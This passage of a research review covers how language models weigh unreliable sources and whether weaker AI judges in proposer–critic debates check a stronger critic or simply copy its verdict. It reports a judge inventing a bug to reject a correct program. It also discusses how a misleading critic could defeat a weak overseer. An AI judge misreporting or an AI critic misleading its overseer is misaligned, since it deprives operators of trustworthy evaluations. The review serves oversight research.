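| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |

The first three models gave the impossible interval little or no credit. But in the marketing and public health threads, the analyst had at least as much influence on all six models with impossible statistics as with valid ones.

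Asking models which source they would rely on most gave a similar result. In the venture capital thread, Opus chose the analyst 94% of the time when the message described only a method and 98% when it gave valid statistics, but only 52% when the statistics included an impossible interval. In the other two versions of the thread, Opus chose the analyst every time despite the impossible statistics.

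### Whether the models could find the flaw

Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but do not use this ability when they combine sources. To test the ability, they showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley measured how often the models named the actual flaw. For the threads, another model read each tested model's written reasoning and recorded whether the tested model had questioned the statistic. GPT-5.4 does not reveal its reasoning, so it is not in the table.

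| Model | Venture capital: alone / in thread | Marketing: alone / in thread | Public health: alone / in thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% / 15% | 15% / 1% | 96% / 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 29% | 7% / 2% | 97% / 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 24% | 0% / 1% | 84% / 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% / 16% | 1% / 5% | 93% / 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 97% / 12% | 0% / 1% | 75% / 1% |

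Models that questioned a statistic often endorsed the analyst anyway. This happened in 48% to 77% of such cases in the venture capital thread, 84% to 96% in the marketing thread and 32% to 96% in the public health thread. In one thread, the analyst's figure was 49%, while the other sources averaged about 82%. Sonnet called the analyst's interval suspicious and unrealistically precise, but still gave the figure significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%.

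A model that doubts a source's interval can still be right to endorse the source, because the data may be sound even if the interval is a typo. The classification was also rough. It marked 21 of 100 sampled traces as questioning the source, and a human annotator agreed on 13 of those.

The marketing results can't show that the models had an ability they didn't use, since they rarely found the flaw even when they saw the message alone. The test may also have been unfair, because the analyst's message did not mention a permutation test, and other tests can give smaller p-values. The message reported a return of 4.2 with an interval of 3.1 to 5.3, which implies, under the usual normal approximation, a p-value far below 0.00003 against a break-even return of 1.

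Public health gives the strongest evidence that models can spot a flaw but don't use that ability when reconciling sources. They usually named the flaw when they saw the source alone, but almost never questioned it in the thread. However, the task also changed, from looking for statistical errors to giving an estimate, which could explain some of the drop.

The isolation test also doesn't measure false alarms. Models that criticise every message might have called even the valid correlation of 0.71 suspiciously high, and the reported rates would not show this. False alarms are less of a worry for the venture capital flaw, because Opus calculated how wide the interval should have been and found the reported one about 50 times too narrow.

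### What the models represented internally

Pradhan and Goley also looked for signs of the flaw inside Qwen and OLMo. When a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, used to test whether the activations contain some piece of information. Pradhan and Goley averaged the activations for messages with suitable methods and for messages with unsuitable ones, and used the difference between the averages as the probe's weights. If the probe separates new messages of the two kinds, the activations contain information that distinguishes them.

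Pradhan and Goley trained each probe on one version and tested it on another, because a probe could otherwise succeed by picking up wording peculiar to one kind of thread. The probe for suitable methods had an AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. The probe for valid statistics had an AUC of 0.52 in Qwen and 0.56 in OLMo.

The first signal carried over even though the unsuitable methods had few words in common across the three versions. It also remained when the researchers removed the effect of message length in OLMo, or of the density of technical terms in both models. They interpret it mainly as a response to the style of credible analysis, but acknowledge that it might instead reflect whether the method suits the task. That would be a better reason to trust the analyst, and it would be consistent with the models' lack of response to unsuitable jargon.

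When the models saw the analyst's message alone, probes could separate valid from impossible statistics, even across versions. Separability was 0.87 in one model and 0.88 in the other, but fell to chance in the threads. Pradhan and Goley infer that combining sources suppresses the signal.

Another explanation is that the model encodes each kind of flaw differently. An interval that is too narrow and a correlation that is too high are different errors, and a model could detect both without representing them the same way internally. A probe built and tested only on venture capital threads scored 0.995 in OLMo, so OLMo's activations still differed between the two intervals, though perhaps only because of their unusual digits.

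The probes also read the activations before the model had written any reasoning. Checking the interval takes arithmetic, which Opus did in writing when it reviewed only the message. The lack of a signal at the end of the prompt means the model had not marked the flaw by then, but might still have found it later.

A probe can show that a model contains information but not that the model uses it, so Pradhan and Goley disrupted Qwen's representation of the analyst's description and restored it one layer at a time to see which layers affected the estimate. The description affected the estimate most in the earlier layers, and the results were nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. Qwen had to answer without reasoning in this test, but the weakness does not depend on reasoning, because the effect remained when reasoning was switched off in four models in the main experiment.

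Further training did little to correct this. Pradhan and Goley tested OLMo after four stages of training, from imitating example answers to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The difference between its responses to suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61 on the index, but the difference between its responses to valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. The 0.06 is clearly above zero, so the training may have taught the model a little about checking numbers. The gain may have been small because published statistics are nearly always consistent, which leaves few inconsistent examples in the training data. Pradhan and Goley did not test this explanation.

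### Asking for a check

They also tried three additions to the prompt. The first was a generic instruction to evaluate all sources critically. The second was a statistical instruction to verify that each source's numbers were consistent. The third was a checklist covering whether the precision matched the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known limits and whether the method suited the study, with an instruction to give less weight to sources that failed.

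The generic prompt changed the index by between −0.02 and +0.11, which was no improvement. The table gives the changes for the other two.

| Model | Statistical prompt: impossible / valid | Checklist: impossible / valid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.24 / −0.05 | −0.39 / −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.15 / −0.17 | −0.45 / −0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.04 / −0.03 | −0.01 / +0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.04 / −0.04 | +0.12 / +0.24 |
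| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | −0.19 / −0.16 | +0.05 / +0.10 |

Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism, which fits Sonnet and OLMo under the statistical prompt, where trust in valid and impossible statistics fell by about the same amount. It does not fit Opus, whose index for impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43 while its index for valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. Nor does it fit Qwen and OLMo under the checklist, which made them trust both kinds of statistics more.

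The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all five models. The gap grew from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus, from 0.08 to 0.23 in Sonnet, and by 0.05 to 0.13 in the others. Opus fails the paper's stricter standard, which requires trust in impossible statistics to fall without any loss of trust in valid ones, because it also trusted valid statistics less. Still, the result suggests that a model can use more of its ability when the prompt names the check, though the operator has to know which check to name.

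### Knowing which source is better and using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) more cleanly separated whether a model recognizes the more reliable source from whether it uses that information. Two sources disagreed about a fact, and the prompt described how often each had been right before. In separate prompts, the model had to say which source had the better record and which account the model itself supported. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged.

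| Model | Identified the better record | Shift in choices after the swap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

Almost every model in the table could identify the more reliable source, but some did not use that information. The second question had no correct answer, so a small shift in a model's choices is not in itself an error, but it is harder to defend when irrelevant details shift those choices more. Changing the order of the text moved an older Qwen model's choices by 44 points, while swapping the records moved them by less than one.

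Two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that already had a structured record of the facts also became 39 and 47 points more sensitive to the sources' track records when given an explicit principle for weighing evidence. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable change. GPT-6 Sol used track records without this help, so ignoring them is not a fixed limitation of language models. But even a model that always follows the source with the better track record is relying on testimony rather than checking the claims.

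Models can also settle a conflict by the kind of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. This preference may often be a good rule, but a model relying on it alone would not catch an impossible interval in an official report.

### Taking sides and staying neutral

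A model with no good way to choose between sources can decline to take a side. How often it does so depends on its role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 900 questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. When answering, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, they read an argument for each side and chose the better one or declared a tie. In another condition, they scored each argument separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral.

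All five models were neutral less often when comparing two arguments as judges than when answering questions, in every category of question. On matters of taste, the difference ranged from 72 to 96 percentage points. When judges scored the arguments separately, they were again less neutral than answerers about taste, controversial issues and unsolved problems. But on questions where the ambiguity lay in how to interpret a short text, four of the five models were more neutral as judges.

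Part of the difference arises because models answer a different question in each role. A judge that rates the argument for live music as the better one has not necessarily decided that live music is better. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the position taken. In training, though, a judge's preference for one side's arguments would still reward that side, whatever the reason for the preference.

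The scoring method also affects how often a judge stays neutral. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave identical scores to 67% of pairs when it scored each answer separately. When it compared the two answers directly, it almost always preferred one, though it could declare a tie. Many of the original ties therefore came from the coarse scale rather than from GPT-5 finding the answers equal.

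### When a compromise is the right verdict

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of tie. A tie is correct when two answers have the same content, a reasonable expression of uncertainty when the difference is so slight that people also struggle to choose, and a failure when people can clearly see that one is better.

Their experiment shows how an instruction can turn good decisions into failures of the last kind. Under an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred an answer to a factual question with added source labels over an otherwise equivalent one 86% of the time. As instructions to ignore citations became stricter, judges stopped preferring worse answers because of them, but also began to declare ties on pairs where one answer omitted a necessary reasoning step. Two human annotators had both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100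 such pairs.

The judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, so a test using only right and wrong answers would have missed the problem. Zhao and colleagues largely solved it by using one model call to remove the citation formatting while keeping details of the reasoning, and another to compare the results. Judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases.

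A tie is also appropriate when a judge's preference depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If the preference changes with the order, the operator should record a tie or ask a person to decide. A tie is more honest than keeping the first verdict, because the judge could not separate the answers.

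Disagreement alone is not a reason for a model to stay neutral. Radharapu and colleagues point out that alcohol laws differ between countries, but a developer may want a model to give the answer that applies where it is used. People can also disagree about questions of fact, and a judge with access to the evidence should check it before calling a question debatable.

For numerical estimates, a compromise makes most sense when the sources measured the same thing with independent errors. Averaging then cancels some of the errors, and more precise sources should count for more. A compromise makes less sense when one source has made a mistake or measured something else. If the analyst puts customer retention at 75% and the others average 46%, an estimate of 60% may limit the size of the error, but it could easily be wrong whichever side is right. An impossibly narrow confidence interval is especially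 harmful in an average weighted by precision, because it would give the analyst's estimate almost all of the weight.

A judge can sometimes report the conflict instead of averaging the sources' figures. One prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) instructs a model to attribute claims to their sources, acknowledge conflicting views and avoid definite statements that the documents do not consistently support. The reader can then see that one source gave 75% and another 46%, which an estimate of 60% would hide. This works in a written report but not in training, where the operator usually needs a single reward.

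The score of five out of ten for the program meant to find the largest number in a list could also be a defensible report of uncertainty, if the operator reads it as a 50% probability that the program works. As a grade, it would be wrong because it would treat a program that fails on every list of negative numbers as half right. Even as a probability, it is a poor final answer when the judge can trace the program on −5, −2 in a few steps.

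## Adding a critic, and whether the judge checks the critic

A critic may suggest a test that the judge would not have thought of, such as trying the program for the largest number on −5, −2. The judge may then trace the program itself, or it may mark the program wrong just because the critic objected. Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts and tried to find out whether the judges were checking the critic's objections or just accepting them.

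### The proposer and critic protocol

A full debate has four steps:

1. The proposer writes an answer to a task.
2. The critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the task and the answer, then agrees or disagrees and gives reasons.
3. The proposer and the critic exchange two rounds of speeches. They write at the same time, so neither sees the other's speech from the current round.
4. A weaker judge reads everything and decides whether the answer is correct.

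The prompt describes this as a collaborative review. The critic loses if it objects to an answer that the judge finds correct, and both sides lose if the answer is wrong and the critic misses the fault.

Consultancy leaves out the critic, and the opening-only formats leave out the speeches in step 3. The researchers reused the same answers across formats wherever they could, so differences in the verdicts come mostly from what else the judge read.

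They chose tasks that a program can mark. They took 976 programming problems with hidden tests from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid.

| Pair | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer solves alone | Judge solves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen, code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
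| Small Qwen, code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss, code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemini, puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Opus, puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |

### What the critic changed

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported that debate beat consultancy on three of the five pairs. Macro-F1 rose by 14.0 points on the large Qwen and Gemini pairs and by 15.7 on the Opus pair. With a simpler judge prompt, the large Qwen gain was only 7.3 points, mainly because the consultancy score rose, so the paper gives the range as 7 to 16 points. The other two pairs showed no effect, though the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

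In June, Elasky and colleagues added olympiad mathematics for three of the pairs. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight combinations of pair and task. The last column gives the percentage-point change in accuracy from consultancy to debate.

| Pair | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Debate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
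| Opus, puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Large Qwen, code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Small Qwen, code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Large Qwen, mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Small Qwen, mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

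The post says that debate helped five of eight pairings and had no effect on "the other two". Its accuracy table shows clear gains on five pairings but not on the other three: the small Qwen pair on both tasks and the gpt-oss pair on code.

One of the five gains disappears when the comparison is with the answer alone. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 after the proposer defended it and 0.746 after a full debate. The critic reversed a drop caused by the proposer's speeches, which the operator could have avoided by leaving those speeches out. For an operator who already shows a judge bare answers, the relevant comparison is between the first and third columns of scores, where the critic's opening adds 7 to 19 points on four of the eight rows and little or nothing on the rest.

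The gains in May came largely from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. On the three pairs that improved, false positives as a share of all verdicts were 7 to 10 percentage points lower in debate than in consultancy, while false negatives hardly changed. Extra text alone did not produce these gains. When the researchers showed the judge two independent consultants instead of one, macro-F1 did not clearly change on the large Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points on the small one.

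The mathematics results need more caution than the others. The May paper had left mathematics out because the correctness of a proposer's final answer often didn't match the soundness of its reasoning in pilot debates. In one debate, the proposer misread a problem about sharing candy among 25 students and answered 300. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and approved the answer without questioning how the proposer had interpreted the problem. In others, the final number was right although a crucial step had no support, so a judge could assess the answer correctly without learning anything from the argument.

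An earlier experiment, which Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026, had the opposite result, with debate doing worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. The worst results came from a format with two proposers. When both had written wrong programs, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. They attributed this to credulous judges that seemed to assume one of two confident debaters must be right. The May paper attributes it to the benchmark instead, and reports flaws in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, such as tests that contradict the instructions. The researchers changed the models, the tasks and the format between the two studies, so the results can't settle which explanation is right.

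### The two proposed conditions

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when it classifies answers better than the judge does from the answer alone and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to verify.

The first condition is stricter than it may sound. Every proposer model was better at checking answers than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of the tasks but classifying 76% to 91% of answers correctly. This was true even on the pairs where debate failed. Debate failed there because the judge could classify answers about as well as the critic.

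A problem called "Construct a tree" illustrates the second condition. A program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program treated every s from n to a maximum as possible. Without a critic, the large Qwen pair's judge retraced the examples in the problem statement, added one trivial case and endorsed the program. With a critic, the judge was told that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the nodes except the root are attached directly to it. The judge derived this bound again and then tried n = 3, s = 3, an input that neither side had run. The smallest sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program was wrong to accept s = 3.

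The researchers measured how often judges did such work by having Claude Opus read the transcripts and fill out a questionnaire with questions about each verdict, such as whether the judge had made its own derivation. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that involved verification.

| Pair | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen, code | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
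| Gemini, puzzles | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus, puzzles | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss, code | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Small Qwen, code | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge verified 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. The small Qwen judge's rate also fell. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points, much smaller than the gpt-oss drop.

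### Whether the second condition matters

Both conditions held on the three pairs that improved, and both failed on the other two. Because the conditions always held or failed together, these five pairs can't show whether the second adds anything to the first.

A simple calculation suggests that the judge may not check the critic. If each judge had copied its critic's verdict without checking it, the judge's macro-F1 would equal the critic's, which we can calculate from the error rates the paper reports for critics.

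| Pair | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer only | Gain if the judge copied, points | Actual gain from the critic's opening, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen, code | 0.856 | 0.661 | +19.5 | +18.5 |
| Gemini, puzzles | 0.898 | 0.719 | +17.9 | +17.7 |
| Opus, puzzles | 0.741 | 0.621 | +12.0 | +14.0 |
| Small Qwen, code | 0.735 | 0.729 | +0.6 | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.731 | 0.789 | −5.8 | −1.6 |

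If the judges had copied their critics, the same pairs would have improved, and by nearly the same amount. The gpt-oss pair fits this explanation worst. Its judge verified least but still did better than its critic, so it can't have followed the critic throughout. In the Blocked Points transcript, it rejected a correct objection and sided with the proposer, when deferring to the critic would have given it the right verdict. A judge that summarises both parties still has to choose between them, and it may choose wrongly.

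The gpt-oss judge's error rate also barely changed when its verification dropped, at 16.7% to 18.1% without a critic and 16.9% to 18.0% with one. Perhaps its written checks had never contributed much to its verdicts, or perhaps reading the critic made up for the missing ones.

Another weakness of the verification rates is that they cover only correct verdicts. A rate of 98% would mean little if the judge also verified 98% of the verdicts it got wrong. The paper gives a few figures for wrong verdicts, and these are lower, as expected. Verification appeared in 35% of the gpt-oss judge's wrong verdicts in consultancy and in none of those in debate, well below the rates for its correct verdicts. However, Claude Opus labelled the traces, and no person checked its labels. It had a different prompt for each kind of right and wrong verdict, which revealed which verdicts were wrong. It could therefore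 have labelled similar reasoning as verification when the verdict was right and as an excuse when it was wrong.

To test the second condition, researchers would need pairs in which only one condition holds. For instance, they could give the gpt-oss judge objections from a much better critic. If its verdicts improved while its verification rate stayed low, the gain would not depend on checking.

### The judge's errors beside the critic's

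If judges adopt their critics' verdicts, we would expect them to repeat the critics' errors too. The table gives false positives and false negatives as percentages of all verdicts. For a critic, a false positive is agreement with a wrong answer, and a false negative is an objection to a right one.

| Pair | Judge, answer only | Judge, debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.8 |
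| Opus, puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 | 18.5 / 0.8 | 20.2 / 1.7 |
| Large Qwen, code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 8.7 / 3.4 | 7.2 / 3.5 |
| gpt-oss, code | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 3.4 | 17.3 / 3.0 |
| Small Qwen, code | 11.3 / 13.8 | 14.9 / 7.5 | 13.0 / 10.7 |

On the first three pairs, the judge's errors in debate nearly match the critic's. The Opus judge is the most suggestive case. It rejected many right answers when it judged alone. With a critic, it rarely rejected them but endorsed slightly more wrong answers, and its critic also tended to endorse wrong answers.

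Similar error totals don't prove copying, because a judge that checks carefully may fail on the same hard tasks as its critic. In the Gemini pair, the judge made 10 errors in 120 verdicts and the critic made 11. With those totals, the judge could have disagreed with its critic on as few as one puzzle or as many as 21.

The researchers tested a stronger judge on the large Qwen pair by replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model, which was also the critic. The judge's macro-F1 from the answer alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, but its score with the critic's opening stayed at about 0.847. With the opening, both judges scored close to the critic's own 0.856, as they would if they had adopted its verdicts. But because the stronger judge and the critic are the same model, they probably share many blind spots, so even careful checking might not have raised the judge's score much.

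The June update gives more direct evidence by separating cases in which the critic was right from those in which it was wrong.

| Pair | Judge's recall, critic right | Judge's recall, critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large Qwen | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Small Qwen | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Recall is 25 to 41 points lower when the critic is wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify the answer themselves. This seems to conflict with their account of the second condition, because the large Qwen judge has the largest gap here and was one of the judges they had described as verifying nearly everything.

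The figures don't suggest that the judges always copied their critics, though. A judge that did would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, but these judges were still right about half the time when the critic was wrong. Some of the gap must also come from task difficulty, because a weaker judge tends to fail on tasks the critic gets wrong, even if it never reads the critic's opinion. The paper mentions this problem when comparing pairs, but the problem also affects the comparison within each pair.

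### An item-level test

To tell whether a judge checks a critic's verdict or just adopts it, an operator needs three verdicts on every answer: the judge's from the answer alone, the critic's, and the judge's after reading the critic. Researchers who study how people use AI advice sort decisions in a similar way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes people who switch to correct advice, switch to wrong advice, rightly keep their first answer, or wrongly keep it. If the judge's first verdict already agrees with the critic's, the case doesn't show whether the judge relies on the critic, so the operator should set it aside.

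Suppose a judge's first verdict differs from the critic's on 200 answers, and the critic is right on 140 of them and the judge on the other 60.

| Judge | Follows the critic when it is right (140) | Follows the critic when it is wrong (60) | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 140 (100%) | 60 (100%) | 140 |
| Follows at random, 70% of the time | 98 (70%) | 42 (70%) | 116 |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 110 (79%) | 30 (50%) | 140 |

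A judge that checks the critic is right no more often than one that copies it, but only the checking judge follows right objections more often than wrong ones. An operator should therefore compare how often a judge follows each kind. Elasky and colleagues reused their answers across formats and prepared the individual verdicts for publication, so others could make this comparison without running new debates.

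Some refinements would make the result easier to interpret:

- The operator should run the judge twice on the answer alone, because some verdicts will change by chance.
- Some prompts should give the critic's verdict without its reasons. If a bare "disagree" moves the judge as much as a full objection does, the judge is not using the reasons.
- Other prompts should contain false objections that are as specific and fluent as true ones. Otherwise, a judge could follow right objections more often merely because they sound better.
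- The operator should compare answers of similar difficulty for the judge. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models and found that a source of the same reliability could help a model where it was weak and harm it where it was strong.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that advice can be correct while its explanation is wrong, so the quality of the critic's reasons should also be recorded separately. In the Blocked Points debate, the critic rightly said that the program fails on the input 0, but it claimed that the program prints 0 when it prints 4. A judge that traced the code would have found that the critic's verdict was correct but its explanation was wrong.

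A judge can also disagree with the critic without checking well. In a debate about the problem "Two Teams", the proposer's program passed every test and the critic agreed with it, but the judge rejected the program after inventing a bug that the preceding line of code prevents. An item-level comparison would correctly count this as a switch away from a right verdict, but a reviewer looking for independent work might be impressed by it.

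Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded verdicts before and after each exchange. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, argued for assigned positions on scientific and technological topics. In one experiment, the researchers gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, either a true or a false general belief about the topic.

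| Claude Sonnet 4's starting belief | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

Overall accuracy changed little in either format, but the judges behaved differently in each. The consultant argued for the truth half the time and drew judges away from true beliefs at least as readily as from false ones, which is the item-level pattern expected from deference. In debate, judges moved slightly further towards their initial beliefs, so they were neither deferring to the better side nor successfully checking its arguments.

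Results for other judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debate, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. People improved from 41% to 58%, but they started below chance and their final score was not clearly above it. The debaters were assigned sides, and there was no critic who was free to agree, so the results don't show how Elasky and colleagues' judges would behave.

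In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should also compare any method of oversight with simply accepting the model's answers. In their study, 192 people answered hard questions with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. The participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. But their final answers were right only 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave.

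For a judge with a critic, the matching baseline is the critic's verdict alone. The judges on the three successful pairs added almost nothing to that baseline, since they scored within about three points of their critics. Operators usually use a weaker judge because they don't fully trust the stronger model, and the critic is a copy of that model. A judge that adopts the critic's verdicts gives no protection if the critic starts to mislead it.

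### Disputes over the metric and the format

Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, raised two objections in a comment on the post. The first was that macro-F1 can favour debate even if the judge is guessing in both formats. In his example, a guesser that endorses half of the answers scores 0.50 and one that endorses 90% scores 0.18. The bias is real but smaller than his example suggests, because if half the answers are right, the second guesser's macro-F1 is about 0.40. Only its F1 for wrong answers is near 0.18.

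Elasky and colleagues accepted that macro-F1 depends on how often a judge endorses answers, and said they would address this in the paper. They had avoided accuracy because it rewards a judge for endorsing too much when proposers are right more than half the time, as theirs were. Using random guessers, they calculated that the bias in macro-F1 is far too small to explain the gain on the large Qwen pair.

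They also reported balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges exactly as Youden's J does. Debate raised it by 5.8 to 14.3 points on the five combinations that improved. Plain accuracy also rose on those five, so the main finding holds with that metric too.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate reason to prefer this measure. Macro-F1 changes with the share of right answers in the test set, even if the judge treats right and wrong answers exactly as before. This makes macro-F1 gains on different pairs hard to compare, though it doesn't distort a comparison of debate with consultancy on the same answers.

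J is also the fraction of the true difference between two models' success rates that a judge will report on average. On the large Qwen pair, J rose from about 0.34 in consultancy to 0.62 in debate, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 3.4 points in consultancy and 6.2 in debate.

Michael's other objection was that the format is "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, since the critic is free to agree. Michael thinks research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case, because otherwise it only compares ways of prompting a grader. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format isn't adversarial. They plan to train models both in a zero-sum game and in a collaborative one, where the two sides earn nothing for agreeing and lose if they agree on a wrong answer.

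Because of this objection, the results show only that a second opinion from a stronger model, given in good faith, often improves a weaker judge's verdicts. They leave open what the judge would do if the critic gained from misleading it, and whether the judge checks the critique or just adopts it would matter most in that case. An operator who wants better labels from critics with known error rates may need only a scaffolded grader.

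### Rebuttals and cost

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. On the three pairs that improved in May, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of tasks, and macro-F1 did not clearly change. The small Qwen judge changed its verdict more often. After reading the later speeches, it switched from rejection to endorsement on 104 programs and from endorsement to rejection on 28. Its total error rate stayed about the same because it endorsed more wrong programs as well as more right ones.

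These results concern verdicts from models that had no training in debate. Rebuttals could still prove useful when models learn from the outcome.

Leaving them out saves a good deal of money. The table gives the estimated cost of judging one task, excluding writing the original answer.

| Pair | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, puzzles | $0.43 | $1.48 | $0.76 | $1.55 |
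| Gemini, puzzles | $0.06 | $0.22 | $0.13 | $0.49 |
| Large Qwen, code | $0.016 | $0.035 | $0.021 | $0.059 |
| Small Qwen, code | $0.009 | $0.022 | $0.012 | $0.033 |
| gpt-oss, code | $0.001 | $0.002 | $0.002 | $0.003 |

On the three pairs that improved in May, a single critique cost a quarter to half as much as a full debate. It also cost less than consultancy, in which the judge reads more text and sees only the proposer's side.

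## Instructing and equipping a judge to check

A judge with a good critic may still copy the critic's verdict. Before adding more models, a builder can change what the judge reads and when, tell it what counts as proof, and give it tools.

### What the judge reads, and in what order

If a judge solves the problem before it reads the proposer's answer, the answer can't influence its solution. This takes two model calls, one with only the task and a second that adds the proposer's answer and the judge's own solution. Telling the judge to "solve it yourself first" in a single prompt is weaker, because the judge has already processed the answer when it starts to write.

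*Do Before You Judge* found that solving the problem first helps only on questions the judge gets right, so it suits a judge that usually answers correctly and seldom repeats the proposer's mistakes. A weaker judge can at least write its tests before reading the arguments. For the largest-number program, it might list −5, −2 as an input and note that the output should be −2. Judges that read the arguments first tend to reuse the tests they find there. In 35% to 70% of the judges' false positives in Elasky and colleagues' programming experiments, the judge ran only test cases that the proposer or critic had published.

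When several judges work on the same answer, each can commit to a verdict before seeing the others'. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had several models independently list the errors in long mathematical solutions before discussing their lists. They compared ways of combining the lists, so their results don't show how much it matters that the models worked independently first. The anchoring experiments are better evidence for this order, since a random earlier score changed the scores of most judges.

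Names, ranks and earlier scores should not reach the judge. Telling the judge to disregard them may not work, and it failed when GPT-4.1 was told to ignore earlier scores, so having a program delete them is safer. The operator can still use a critic's track record by combining it with the judge's verdict outside the model.

The judge needs the original task and the raw results. In Elasky and colleagues' prompt for visual puzzles, the only authoritative sources were the example grids, the proposer's predicted grid and the critic's official verdict. The judge could use the speeches only as optional evidence, and had to ignore anything in them that conflicted with the grids.

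### What counts as proof

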